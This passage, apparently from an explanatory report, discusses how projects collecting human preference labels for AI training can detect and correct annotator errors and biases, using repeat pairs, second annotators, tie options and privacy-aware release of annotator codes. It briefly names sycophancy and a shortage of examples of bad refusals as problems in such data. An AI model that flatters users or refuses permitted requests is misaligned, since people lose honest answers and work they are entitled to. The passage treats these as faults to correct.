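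To correct a bias that most annotators share, the developer has to suspect it first and then target it specifically. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues used extra pairs to counter biases toward length and jargon, and a developer could penalize agreement to counter sycophancy. If the problem is the choice of responses, as when OpenAI's safety data contained too few bad refusals, relabelling won't fix it, and the developer has to collect different responses.

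### Changing how projects collect labels

The right repair depends on the cause of the errors, so projects should record enough to identify it. They can show some pairs twice to the same annotator, with the sides swapped, and give some to a second annotator. This helps separate random clicking from consistent differences in taste. Neither check reveals a bias that the annotators share, so the project also needs some pairs in which the worse response is longer, more flattering or more confident.

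Repeating a sample of pairs is enough to estimate annotators' overall self-consistency. A project that uses 600 of its 10,000 labels on repeats can estimate it to within three or four percentage points. Measuring how people split on every pair would be too expensive, because Lin and colleagues calculate that a single evenly divided pair takes 97 labels to estimate to within 10 percentage points.

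Dataset publishers could release a random code for each annotator and the time each label took, so that outsiders could check the annotators as well as the labels. Codes and timings might still help someone identify an annotator, so publishers should tell annotators what they will release and round the times when exact times aren't needed.

Annotators also need a way to say that two responses are equally good, and a separate way to say that they can't judge. The developer can then treat ties as even splits in training and send the pairs that annotators couldn't judge to someone with the right expertise.

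Wu suggests asking annotators how confident they are, checking their choices for consistency across several comparisons, or having them state their criteria before they choose. His experiments didn't test these changes. A project could test them by randomly assigning annotators to the old and new procedures, then comparing how often each group repeats its choices and how often it picks the worse response when that response is longer.
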